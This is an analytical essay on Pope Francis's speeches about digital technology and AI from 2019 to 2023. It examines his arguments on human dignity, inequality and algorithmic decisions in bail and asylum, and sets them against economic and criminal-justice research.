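# Pope Francis on digital technology and AI, 2019 to 2023

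## The speeches, their occasions and the ideas behind them

Pope Francis, the Argentine Jesuit Jorge Mario Bergoglio, led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in 2025. Early in his papacy he wrote about technology mainly in connection with the environment and the poor. From 2019 he addressed artificial intelligence more directly. Nine speeches and messages from February 2019 to December 2023 contain most of what he said on the subject in those years. His audiences included bioethicists, Silicon Valley executives and the United Nations General Assembly.

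Popes have taken an interest in industry before. In the nineteenth century, Leo XIII backed workers' right to form unions and earn a living wage while also defending private property (Wachtel, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley Is Turning to the Catholic Church*). Francis (2020) gave his own reason in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, writing that AI stands "at the very heart of the epochal change we are experiencing" because it now enters into medical, economic and social decisions. He claimed no technical expertise, and wrote that believers have "no ready-made ideas" about how to respond. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, gave a more institutional explanation in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Vatican Is Wooing Silicon Valley*. He said the Church used to be optimistic about technology, now feels it has to say no more often,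 and will fall behind if it can't do so productively.

### Nine statements

The series had forerunners. In January 2018, for instance, Francis wrote to the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI and robotics should serve humanity and protect "our common home", a line he quoted again the following year. The main statements are these:

- 25 February 2019: Francis gave his *Address to Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019) to the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body that studies bioethics and, from that year, robotics and AI. It was the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary, and the Vatican's notice of the *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019) gives the theme as "Roboethics: Humans, machines and health".
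- 27 September 2019: he received the members of a Vatican seminar called "The Common Good in the Digital Age" and gave them his *Address to the Participants in the Seminar* (2019).
- 14 November 2019: he spoke to some 80 people at a congress on protecting children online, which Gomes (2019) covered in *Pope urges concrete, urgent action to prevent abuse of minors*. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook took part, according to Reuters' *Pope tells tech companies they are responsible for child safety* (2019).
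- 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Academy for Life, read out the text that Francis had prepared for its assembly. The president of the European Parliament attended, and participants signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge, the same day.
- 25 September 2020: he sent a *Video Message to the Seventy-Fifth Meeting of the General Assembly* (2020) to the United Nations, and mentioned AI only in passing. Pandemic rules allowed one delegate per country in the hall, as the Holy See Mission's *Pope Francis Addresses UN General Assembly* (2020) records.
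- 10 January 2023: in his *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023) he greeted the pledge's first signatories, among them the president of Microsoft and a vice-president of IBM, along with Jewish and Muslim delegations who were joining them.
- 20 February 2023: he returned to the Academy for Life with his *Address to the Members of the Pontifical Academy for Life* (2023), at a meeting on the person, emerging technologies and the common good.
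- 27 March 2023: he gave his *Address to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023) to a private annual gathering of technologists and Church representatives.
- 8 December 2023: he signed *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, which he addressed to heads of state, religious leaders and the general public. The Vatican released it on 14 December, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *World Day of Peace 2024*.

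Five of the nine texts date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In those years Francis was mostly thinking of AI as software that mines people's data, shapes what they read, feeds into decisions about them or does their jobs. He mentions systems that write fluent text only in the December 2023 message, where he notes that they "hallucinate", meaning that they produce plausible but unfounded statements.

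### The September 2019 conference

Two Vatican departments organised the seminar of 26 to 28 September 2019. They were the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, under Cardinal Peter Turkson, and the Pontifical Council for Culture, under Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi. The participants' stated aim was to agree on ethical criteria that could guide people facing problems with digital technology.

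Lyman (2019), in *Here's What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs Went to ...*, reported from inside the event, where executives from Facebook, Mozilla, Western Digital and Accenture sat among bishops, academics and at least one Nobel laureate. Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, got a laugh by explaining that he looks for businesses that appeal to at least one of the "seven deadly sins". He said LinkedIn's was greed, since it helps people earn more money next year. He also said, more seriously, that it is hard to be moral in a business that profits by indulging human nature in billions of people.

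Bishop Paul Tighe, one of the organisers, said that people formed their ideas of what is moral in largely homogeneous societies with shared traditions, and now have to find shared values in the largest and most diverse community possible. Even agreement on values may not be enough. Gavin Corn, a cybersecurity director at Facebook who came in a personal capacity, told the meeting that "you have to be moral and very, very fast". He described the live video of the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, earlier that year. Everyone at the company agreed that nobody should see it, and fewer than 200 people had viewed it when Facebook took it down. But users made around 900 altered versions to get past the company's filters, and the video still spread, although Facebook blocked 1.5 million uploads and copies in the first day.

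When Francis met the group on the Friday, he raised a problem similar to Tighe's. He acknowledged that it must be hard for specialists from so many fields and countries to state principles in language everyone could accept, and he encouraged them to keep trying. He also suggested that they connect their work to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are about the closest thing there is to a worldwide list of agreed aims.

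### The Minerva Dialogues

The March 2023 address had a more secluded setting, the Minerva Dialogues. These began in 2016, when the Vatican invited prominent technologists to discuss AI ethics at Santa Maria sopra Minerva, a church in Rome. Galileo had to renounce his astronomy in the church's convent in 1633. In Wachtel's Atlantic article, Hoffman said it felt "a little bit weird" to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors.

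Éric Salobir, a French priest and former banker, helped found the meetings and recruited Hoffman by turning up at his door in California. Salobir also runs Optic, a research network that the Dominican order created in 2012 to bring technologists and the Church together. Heilweil (2019), in *Deliver Us From A.I.?*, reports Salobir's argument that people who run technology companies constantly face ethical questions, take the blame if things go badly, and need somewhere to talk off the record. The Minerva meetings also take place behind closed doors. Hoffman went on to bring other executives, and part of his pitch was that the Catholics there don't try to convert anyone and often just ask questions. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft have both attended, though neither has said much about it in public. Because the meetings are private, outsiders can read what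 the pope told the participants but have little way of knowing what they thought of it.

Francis spoke to them on a Monday, four months after ChatGPT's release. Over the preceding weekend, AI-generated pictures of him in a white puffer coat had gone viral and fooled many people. Aleteia's *Pope Francis calls for ethical AI use, days after viral fake pic* treats the timing as a coincidence, since the meeting had surely been scheduled well in advance, and notes that he did not mention the pictures. He didn't discuss chatbots either. Most of the address concerned human dignity, inequality and what data can and cannot measure about a person, themes he had raised well before the chatbot boom.

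### Dignity, the common good and the technocratic paradigm

In Catholic teaching, human dignity is the equal worth every person has simply by being human, and nothing a person does or fails to do can remove it. Francis bases it on the belief that God made human beings in his own image, but he presented it to the Minerva audience as something believers and nonbelievers could agree on. He asked them to make it "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies". His test was whether a technology helps people respect that dignity, which it cannot take away, and express it more fully in their lives. He illustrated disregard for human dignity with a story about the Tower of Babel, in which the builders wept whenever a brick fell but said nothing when a worker fell.

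Two engineers could accept the criterion and still disagree about whether a particular product meets it. Francis called for inclusive dialogue but gave them no other way to settle the disagreement.

The common good means the social conditions that let all people, and each person, flourish, which is different from the greatest total benefit. A system that makes a million people slightly better off and ruins a hundred might increase the total benefit, but Francis would not approve of it, because he held that the common good "cannot be separated from the specific good of each individual". He told the 2019 seminar that its work would continue until no one was the victim of a system, however efficient. Taken strictly, that might rule out almost any large technology, since most of them leave somebody worse off. He can't have meant this, given how warmly he spoke of engineering and medicine. It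 seems more reasonable to read him as saying that a gain for the many doesn't cancel what is owed to those who lose.

His third idea, the "technocratic paradigm", comes from *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on care for the environment. The phrase describes a way of thinking that treats efficiency and technical control as the measure of everything. He sets it out in paragraphs 102 to 114, beginning with gratitude for medicine, railways, computers and even the beauty of an aircraft. He then argues that nuclear energy, information technology and genetics give those who have the knowledge, and above all the money, an "impressive dominance" over everyone else. Francis rejects the common assumption that any increase in such power is progress, because people's technical means have grown without a matching growth in "human responsibility, values and conscience".

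He then turns to habits of mind, arguing that people once worked with what nature offered but now treat the world as formless material from which to extract as much as they can. When they extend this method from the laboratory to society, they begin to treat choices about how to live together as technical ones. He therefore claims that technological products "are not neutral", because they set up a framework that conditions how people live, often along lines that suit powerful groups. In his account, the economy then adopts each advance for profit, specialists lose sight of the whole, and people look for a technical remedy to each problem without addressing the common cause.

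Francis argues that power has outgrown responsibility, citing cases such as the atomic bombs of 1945 and the machinery of totalitarian states. These cases show that people can use great power terribly, but they don't establish that responsibility has failed to grow, which would need some comparison over time. A critic could point to drug trials, aviation safety or data protection law as evidence that it has grown. Francis allows that societies have "certain superficial mechanisms" but thinks they lack the ethics and self-restraint to go with them. He argued similarly in March 2023, when he welcomed the emerging consensus on values such as transparency and privacy, and the efforts at international regulation, but still quoted the sentence about responsibility.

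Two claims in the passage are also in tension. In paragraph 108 Francis calls it "inconceivable" nowadays to employ technology as a mere instrument, because its logic comes to dominate those who use it. Four paragraphs later he writes that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology", and gives the example of small producers' cooperatives that choose less polluting methods. The claims are consistent if escaping that logic is possible but rare, which is roughly what he says. His speeches on AI draw on both views. He quoted the line about freedom to the United Nations in 2020, and the line about responsibility to the Academy for Life and the Minerva group in 2023.

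Francis later described AI as "above all else a tool". Michael Hanby, a Catholic thinker and professor at the Catholic University of America, objected, telling The Atlantic that AI shapes its users in ways they don't always choose. But Francis had made much the same point in 2020, writing that such tools shape the world and engage people's consciences. The two men perhaps disagree less about whether technology is neutral than about how far good intentions can make up for its influence.

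### How much weight a papal speech carries

Catholics owe more assent to some papal statements than to others. Solemn definitions of doctrine rank highest and are very rare; Catholic World Report's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* gives those of 1854 and 1950, both about Mary, as recent examples. Encyclicals are among the weightier forms of a pope's everyday teaching, his "ordinary magisterium". An address to a visiting group normally ranks lower. None of the nine statements on technology is an encyclical or defines a doctrine.

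The authority of a papal statement depends only partly on the type of document. The Second Vatican Council, in a passage that the Diocese of Gary's *What exactly is an encyclical?* quotes, taught that a pope's mind can also be known from how often he repeats a teaching and from his manner of speaking. EWTN, a Catholic broadcaster, adds that a single address usually mixes teachings of several levels of authority. So when Francis told the Minerva group that every person has intrinsic dignity, he was restating settled Catholic teaching, but his remark in the same speech about what the evidence on digital technology suggests depends on that evidence. Francis strengthened some of the newer material by repeating it. In the footnotes to the 2023 peace message, he cites his own addresses of September 2019, February 2020 and March 2023, so points he first made to small audiences now appear in a text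 for the whole world.

Popes usually draft such texts with advisers and take responsibility for the result. Lyman says Cardinal Turkson, who hosted the 2019 conference, helped write *Laudato si'*. The speeches also reuse earlier work. In January 2023 Francis told the Rome Call signatories that AI affects how people understand the world and themselves, in nearly the same words Paglia had read out in 2020. Other passages, like the one about the bricks, read as though he might have improvised them.

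Small changes of wording from one speech to the next call for some caution, since they may come from a different adviser or translator. The Vatican published two English versions of the February 2023 address. In one, Francis begins "I offer you a warm welcome!", and in the other, the press office's *Audience with members of the Pontifical Academy for Life* (2023), he begins "I welcome you warmly!"

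## Inequality as the test of technical progress

### The 2019 argument and its two examples

Pope Francis's main argument in his September 2019 address was that humanity will benefit from technology only to the degree that people use it ethically, so responsibility and values have to develop along with the machines. He said that technological advances would not be "true and real progress" if they caused "increasingly evident inequalities". If so-called progress became an enemy of the common good, he warned, it would lead to a regression to "a form of barbarism dictated by the law of the strongest".

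Both sentences are conditional. Francis said in 2019 that nobody should call technology progress if it widened inequality, but he didn't claim that it was doing so. He seems to use "barbarism" to mean a society in which the strong decide and everyone else lives with the result, so he was already thinking about power as well as money.

The English translation of Pope Francis's *Udienza ai partecipanti al Seminario “Il bene comune nell’era digitale”* (2019) slightly blurs his point about inequality. The Italian calls inequalities "sempre più marcate" (ever more marked), meaning that they were growing, but a reader of the English might think he objected to inequality becoming more visible. In the Italian, he tells the participants that the success of their work will depend "also" (*anche*) on whether economic, educational, technological, social and cultural inequalities shrink, so equality was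 one measure of progress among others.

He gave two examples of technologies that could do good or harm. One was robots, which could end the arduous, risky and repetitive jobs that emerged with the industrial revolution. But a company that used them only to increase profits could deprive thousands of people of work, "putting their dignity at risk". This seems to conflict with Catholic teaching, in which nobody can lose their dignity by losing a job. Francis had explained what he meant two years earlier at a factory in Genoa, in his *Encounter with Representatives of the World of Work* (2017). He imagined someone pensioned off at 35 or 40 who can eat and support a family, asked whether that person has dignity, and answered no, "because I do not work". He seems to use "dignity" there to mean the standing people gain by contributing, which they can lose. He said the goal was "work for all" and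 not "income for all". So he would still object if a government taxed the robots' owners and closed the income gap entirely by paying displaced workers their old wages.

His other example was AI in debates on major social issues. AI could give more people reliable information and help sound analysis prevail, but it could also let people circulate "tendentious opinions and false data" as never before, manipulate the opinions of millions and endanger the institutions that keep civil peace. Francis doesn't mention inequality here, but anyone who can shift the views of millions has power over them that they don't have in return.

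In December 2023 Francis returned to the subject, warning that the hallucinations of text-writing systems become a serious problem when disinformation campaigns use them to spread false news, which makes people trust the media less. He also listed election interference among the dangers. His main remedy for users was education in critical thinking, especially for the young, which leaves much of the work of spotting falsehoods to users themselves.

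### From a warning to a claim of fact

In the text that Archbishop Paglia read out in February 2020, Francis no longer treated growing inequality as hypothetical. He wrote that algorithms extract data from the traces people leave online, and that others use the data to control people's habits, often without their knowledge, for commercial or political ends. He called this an asymmetry, in which "a select few know everything about us while we know nothing about them". He thought it dulled critical thought and the conscious exercise of freedom. Inequalities "expand enormously", he wrote, and knowledge and wealth gather in a few hands, "with grave risks for democratic societies".

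Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, since no company knows everything about anyone, and journalists, regulators and shareholders know a good deal about large companies. A weaker version is hard to dispute, because a company can compare one user's behaviour with that of millions of others, while the user usually can't see what the company has inferred or how it uses the inference. This inequality has little to do with income, since a rich user may be as exposed as a poor one. When Francis returned to the passage in December 2023, citing the 2020 text in a footnote, he wrote more cautiously that inequalities "could grow out of proportion".

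Pope Francis made his most direct factual claim about technology and inequality in March 2023, when he told the Minerva group that "evidence to date suggests that digital technologies have increased inequality in our world". He cited no study. He was referring to differences in both wealth and "access to political and social influence", and he asked whether growing inequality might make people lose their sense of a shared destiny.

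He then argued that a false idea of merit can make the problem worse. He granted that there is "a sound basis" for rewarding merit and effort. But he warned that people may come to see the wealth of the few as earned and the poverty of the many as their own fault, and so conclude that the rich needn't do anything about it, even though people start out with very different amounts of money, schooling and social connections.

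Francis cited his 2017 Genoa speech for this, but he had gone further there. He called meritocracy a "disvalue" that was becoming "a way of ethically legitimizing inequality". He imagined two children born with different talents or opportunities. The economy treats the difference as merit and pays them accordingly, and by the time they retire the inequality between them has multiplied. He considered talent itself an unearned gift, so his argument would hold even if every child had the same money and schooling. It would also apply to a software founder who grew up poor and had only talent to start with. That founder could answer the 2023 version, because it depends on unequal starting points.

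The factual claim that digital technology has increased inequality is separate from the moral claim that technology which increases inequality isn't true progress. An economist could accept the first and reject the second, arguing that a wider gap is acceptable if everyone ends up richer.

### Evidence on AI, pay and jobs

Francis was talking about digital technologies in general, so long-run figures are more relevant to his claim than studies of AI. One such figure is the labour share, the part of the value businesses produce that goes to workers rather than owners. In the United States it was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It reached 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest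 level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Some researchers blame decades of automation, which would support Francis. But weaker unions and foreign competition are rival explanations, and most of the fall came before generative AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports one economist's view that even recent productivity gains predate AI.

Some of the best evidence on inequality among workers goes against Francis. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his co-authors of more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average, but by around 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience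 who worked without it.

Guillermo Cruces of the University of Nottingham and his colleagues found something similar outside the workplace. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), they gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve and let a randomly chosen group use AI. Without AI, the more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. Because AI access was assigned at random, this is strong evidence that AI narrowed the gap, at least on that task. The researchers then tested people without AI, and underlying differences in skill still mattered. The benefit may therefore depend on who controls access to the tool and at what price.

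Better performance does not necessarily lead to better pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares wages before and after 2023 in 321 American occupations, using records of where people actually use AI. Edlich and Slok estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, relative to the less exposed. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners and no detectable effect on employment. They infer that companies are keeping the gains by holding down pay.

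If they are right, Francis's worry about robots and profits applies to AI too. But only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a CNBC story. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, thinks the sample is too small to be convincing. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has changed wages much in any industry or group.

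凤凰网 also reports a comparison by David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT that suggests why help for novices can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Over forty years, the number of accounting clerks in America fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%. The number of stock clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Computers changed both jobs. Autor argues that the effect depends largely on whether a technology takes over the expert part of a job or makes the job easier to enter. A tool that lets beginners do what only veterans could may open the job to more people but lower its pay, and it isn't obvious whether Francis should count that as a gain for equality.

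The clearest warning sign concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. It found no general loss of jobs. But from November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. This was mostly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

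Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this pattern without claiming that AI caused it. The pattern weakens when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They find that jobs adjusted but base pay didn't, while Edlich and Slok find the adjustment in pay instead. Both could be right, since one team studied whole occupations and the other studied age groups within them, but for now their findings don't support each other.

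Other studies add to the uncertainty. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American companies that adopted AI. But Leigh reports that in Denmark the companies adopting chatbots don't account for the fall in early-career jobs. Better-off workers can lose out too. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that wages have stagnated since 2023 in the Beijing neighbourhoods most exposed to generative AI, even though these still attract highly skilled workers. That could narrow the wage gap, but only by holding back people who were doing well.

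The case for Francis is probably stronger when it comes to owners. When AI takes over a task, part of the income from that task passes from the worker to whoever owns the system. Leigh cites a model by Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics and his colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Households that already own more gain more, and the higher returns compound. Pay could therefore become more equal while total incomes become less equal. This result has only been modelled, not measured, and a lot depends on competition. In a speech covered in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" whose benefits spread widely, or a handful of winning companies and their investors could take most of the gains. He added that no one knows how widely the gains will be shared.

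Most of these figures come from the United States, but Francis was talking about the world. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines that earn money by selling services abroad, so AI could narrow gaps within offices in rich countries while widening gaps between countries. Studies of pay and hiring also can't test what Francis said about political influence. His claim about income is plausible when applied to the long rise in what owners receive, but nobody has yet shown that AI is increasing inequality among workers overall.

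### Rising incomes and a wider gap

The moral claim needs a different kind of test. Suppose a new technology raises poor people's income from 10 to 15 and rich people's from 100 to 200. Everyone is better off, but the gap has grown from 90 to 185, and the rich now have about 13 times as much as the poor, up from 10 times.

By the 2019 wording, this doesn't seem to be true progress, because the technology has caused greater inequality. Francis doesn't say that it would be better to do without the technology, or that making the rich poorer would be progress. Still, the verdict fits poorly with his concern in the same address for the victims of a system, since this case may have no victims.

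In December 2023 Francis worded the test differently, saying that developments are not true progress if they fail to make life better for everyone and "on the contrary aggravate inequalities and conflicts". Under this wording, a technology is ruled out only if it fails on both counts, and the imagined one fails only on inequality. So it may be permissible under the later wording, though not endorsed.

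It is unclear whether Francis intended the change. His footnote cites the 2019 address, as if he were only restating it. It also cites a paragraph of *Laudato si'* from which he drew the idea that genuine progress brings a better world and a higher quality of life. The new sentence seems to combine the two tests. The words "on the contrary" suggest that he saw improving everyone's life and worsening inequality as opposites. If so, he may not have considered a technology that does both.

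Many economists would say the case is clearly progress. Someone with 15 can buy medicine or schooling that someone with 10 can't, even if someone else has 200. Critics made this kind of objection to Francis's writings on the environment. A commentator at Reason complained that Francis celebrated progress without understanding how it had lifted billions out of abject poverty, and an opinion writer for Fox News argued that industrial growth had improved life for the very people he wanted to help. This history weighs seriously against the 2019 wording, though it doesn't show that the gains had to come with wide inequality.

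The same question may soon arise on a larger scale. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter listing "major gains in living standards" and large-scale job losses as possible results of AI (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). If those gains came with greater inequality, they would not count as real progress under Francis's 2019 test.

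Francis's best reply draws on what he told the Minerva group about influence. Some things depend on how much a person has compared with others. If political influence followed money exactly, the share held by the poor in the example would fall from about 9% to 7%, even as their incomes rose by half. The rich could then use their larger share to weaken labour laws or keep competitors out, and the incomes of the poor might fall back to 12. The rich could also bid up the price of housing, so that an income of 15 buys less than it seems to.

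This reply is persuasive only as far as money buys influence, which varies by country. It also gives a narrower reason for objecting to inequality than the 2019 wording requires, because it treats the gap as harmful for what the rich can do with it. If a country stopped the rich from using their 200 to gain power over everyone else, much of the objection to the example would disappear. The asymmetry Francis described in 2020 would remain, because a few companies could still know far more about people than people know about them, whatever anyone earned.

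## Algorithms and decisions about people

### Francis's view of the machine

Companies and governments that know a great deal about people can use that knowledge to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines, using data. Francis's objections to such decisions begin with his view of what computers are.

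In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019), Francis told the Academy for Life that the name "artificial intelligence" is effective but "may risk being misleading". He said that machines usefully do servile work, which "robot" originally referred to, but remain "qualitatively distant from the human prerogatives of knowledge and action". He thought this difference could make them "socially dangerous", because people hastily attribute human capacities to machines and may end up letting devices decide what a life is worth.

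Machines have since gone well beyond servile work. By late 2026, AI systems could do original mathematics and finish long programming jobs with little help. Francis's account of what machines are good for now looks dated, but these advances less clearly undermine his claim that humans and machines differ in kind. He connected human thought with experience and consciousness, rather than naming a level of performance that machines would never reach, and a system could presumably prove theorems without experiencing anything.

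Many people in AI would reply that intelligence is simply what a system can do. If a program solves new problems, finds its own mistakes and explains its answers, it is hard to see what is gained by denying that it knows something. People judge one another's knowledge by performance too. A teacher who accepts a student's proof as evidence of understanding needs a reason to treat the same proof differently when a machine wrote it. This seems a good objection to what Francis said about knowledge. It is a weaker objection to what he said about action, because he had conscience and moral autonomy in mind, and a correct proof is not evidence of either.

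In 2019 Francis treated the question of how AI differs from the human person as partly open, and asked for a better understanding of what intelligence and conscience mean in this context. By December 2023 he wrote of an "unbridgeable gap" between the two. He called AI systems "fragmentary" because they can only imitate or reproduce certain functions of human intelligence. The number of those functions has grown a lot since then, but test results can't settle whether the gap is unbridgeable, because that claim rests on his idea of the person.

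Some people who build these systems see them very differently. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described its model Claude to The Atlantic as a thinking, feeling entity in need of "moral formation". Francis would probably have called that a hasty attribution. Most of his case against algorithmic decisions doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns what data can show about a person and what people owe one another. It would apply even to a machine that understood everything it read.

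### Human will and automatic calculation

In the February 2020 text, Francis wrote that important medical, economic and social decisions now result from both human will and "a series of algorithmic inputs". He thought this made it harder to understand the object of an act, foresee its effects and "define the contribution of each factor". In Catholic moral theology, the object of an act is roughly what the person is choosing to do. An observer can't easily tell whether a judge who sets bail after reading a risk score has weighed the case or only approved the score.

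A randomised trial can partly separate the two contributions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge could release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to estimate whether the person would miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turned the estimates into a recommendation. The researchers showed judges the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

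Judges who hadn't seen the tool's recommendation agreed with it about 70% of the time, compared with about 76% for judges who had. Seeing the recommendation therefore moved a net total of roughly six decisions in a hundred towards it. But the trial results don't show which defendants' decisions changed, so Francis's difficulty remains in individual cases, where a defendant might want to know whether to blame the judge or the tool.

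### The argument of March 2023

Pope Francis made his fullest argument to the Minerva Dialogues. He started from human dignity, which he said requires people to recognise that "a person's fundamental value cannot be measured by data alone". The word "alone" is a little odd, since in Catholic teaching nothing can measure that value. A more serious difficulty is that a risk score estimates the chance of an event, such as a missed court date, rather than anyone's value. The premise applies when people treat the estimate as a verdict on the person, which is easy to do with a label like "high risk".

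He then said that data on a person's "makeup and prior behaviour", often collected secretly, can carry society's prejudices. Research on criminal justice gives this a good deal of support. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of studies on AI and judges, points out that researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. Many crimes never reach the records, and the number that do depends partly on police resources. Leaving out sensitive facts doesn't always help. Tools that predict reoffending don't use race, but they usually include age, and black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. Ignoring sex can make a tool overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

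Better data wouldn't remove the whole problem either. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk. Its labels are equally accurate for both groups, since 60% of the people labelled do reoffend. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 40%, and 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise all these measures at once. Neither can a human judge who sorts people into the same two categories, so this part of the problem isn't unique to algorithms.

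Francis's next premise was that nobody should use past behaviour to deny a person "the opportunity to change, grow and contribute to society". He probably meant that the past may count as evidence but must not settle the matter for good, since he can't have meant to stop human judges from considering a criminal record. Even this reading would constrain design, because an old conviction that stays in the data counts against someone however much they have changed, unless the designers reduce its weight over time.

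From these premises, Francis concluded that people "should be cautious about delegating judgements" to algorithms in social and economic decisions, and that they cannot allow algorithms to exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change".

Mercy is perhaps the hardest point for an engineer to answer, because mercy isn't a prediction. A judge could know exactly how likely someone is to reoffend and still have to decide whether to give them another chance. Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest trained in computer science, also offers a practical reason for mercy. When he suggested to Olah that Anthropic teach Claude about forgiveness, he said that people behave better when they have some hope of being forgiven.

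But human discretion allows prejudice as well as mercy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of Virginia, where officials introduced a tool to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while black defendants got longer sentences. A rough simulation suggested that always following the tool would have led to fewer people in prison, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending. Here the tool was more lenient than the judges because the legislature had wanted leniency.

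### Caution, refusal and a longer list

Francis had been much blunter two months before the Minerva address. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), he said "it is not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, using asylum seekers as his example. He gave no exceptions and did not mention accuracy. In the Minerva address in March, he asked for caution over a much wider range of decisions.

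The example of asylum may explain some of the difference. A country that wrongly refuses a refugee may send them back to be killed, while someone whom a bank wrongly refuses can try another bank. Yet the premises Francis set out in March fit asylum less well than bail. An asylum case depends mostly on the danger a person faces at home, so their capacity to change and leave the past behind matters little. The concern about prejudiced data still applies.

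How much the January sentence rules out depends on what "entrusted" means. Glatz (2023), in *Artificial intelligence must not hurt the most vulnerable, pope says*, reported that authorities were using iris and fingerprint recognition, and software that gathers online data, to screen, track and prioritise migrants. None of these tools necessarily decides a claim. But a program that ranks a family last may greatly affect their lives, and Francis didn't say whether using one counts as entrusting a decision to an algorithm.

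Francis gave his longest list of such decisions in the December 2023 message, writing that AI systems could in future determine whether someone is reliable enough for a mortgage, suitable for a job, likely to reoffend, or entitled to asylum or social assistance. This time he didn't call these decisions unacceptable in themselves. He warned that the systems lack "different levels of mediation", so that one systematic error can spread through many cases and produce inequality across a society. A fault in lending software used by every branch of a bank, for example, can harm more applicants than one prejudiced loan officer. He also repeated his March demands about mercy and the chance to change. In January he had flatly rejected algorithmic decisions about asylum, but in December he included them among decisions that call for safeguards. The message does not withdraw the January statement, and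 reading the list as permission would be a mistake.

Officials were already using software to assess the risk of reoffending, though Francis placed all this "in the future". One of the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation dates from the 1990s, and most tools now in use are still fairly simple statistical checklists.

### How judges compare with risk scores

The December message also says that algorithms offer "only statistical approximations" of the future. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and 60 of them will reoffend if released. The score may be perfectly calibrated, giving each defendant a 60% chance of reoffending, but a judge can't tell from it which 40 will not. Jailing all 100 would take away the freedom of those 40 for crimes they would not have committed, while releasing all 100 would lead to 60 people reoffending.

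Some scores also rank people rather poorly. One review of six American pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy, on which random guessing would score 0.5. The measure is roughly how often a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to offend than to someone who doesn't.

None of this shows that a human would do better. A judge with only the same information can't pick out the 40 either. If the judge tried, jailing 60 of the 100 more or less at random, about 52 decisions would match what the defendants would have done, compared with 60 if the judge jailed everyone. To beat the score, the judge needs to notice something that isn't in the data and interpret it correctly.

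Judges often don't manage this, according to the best-known comparison, which Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues published in 2018. They chose bail decisions in which the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so that judges' views about punishment wouldn't confuse the comparison. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. Because courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, people released by lenient judges could stand in for similar people jailed by strict ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions.

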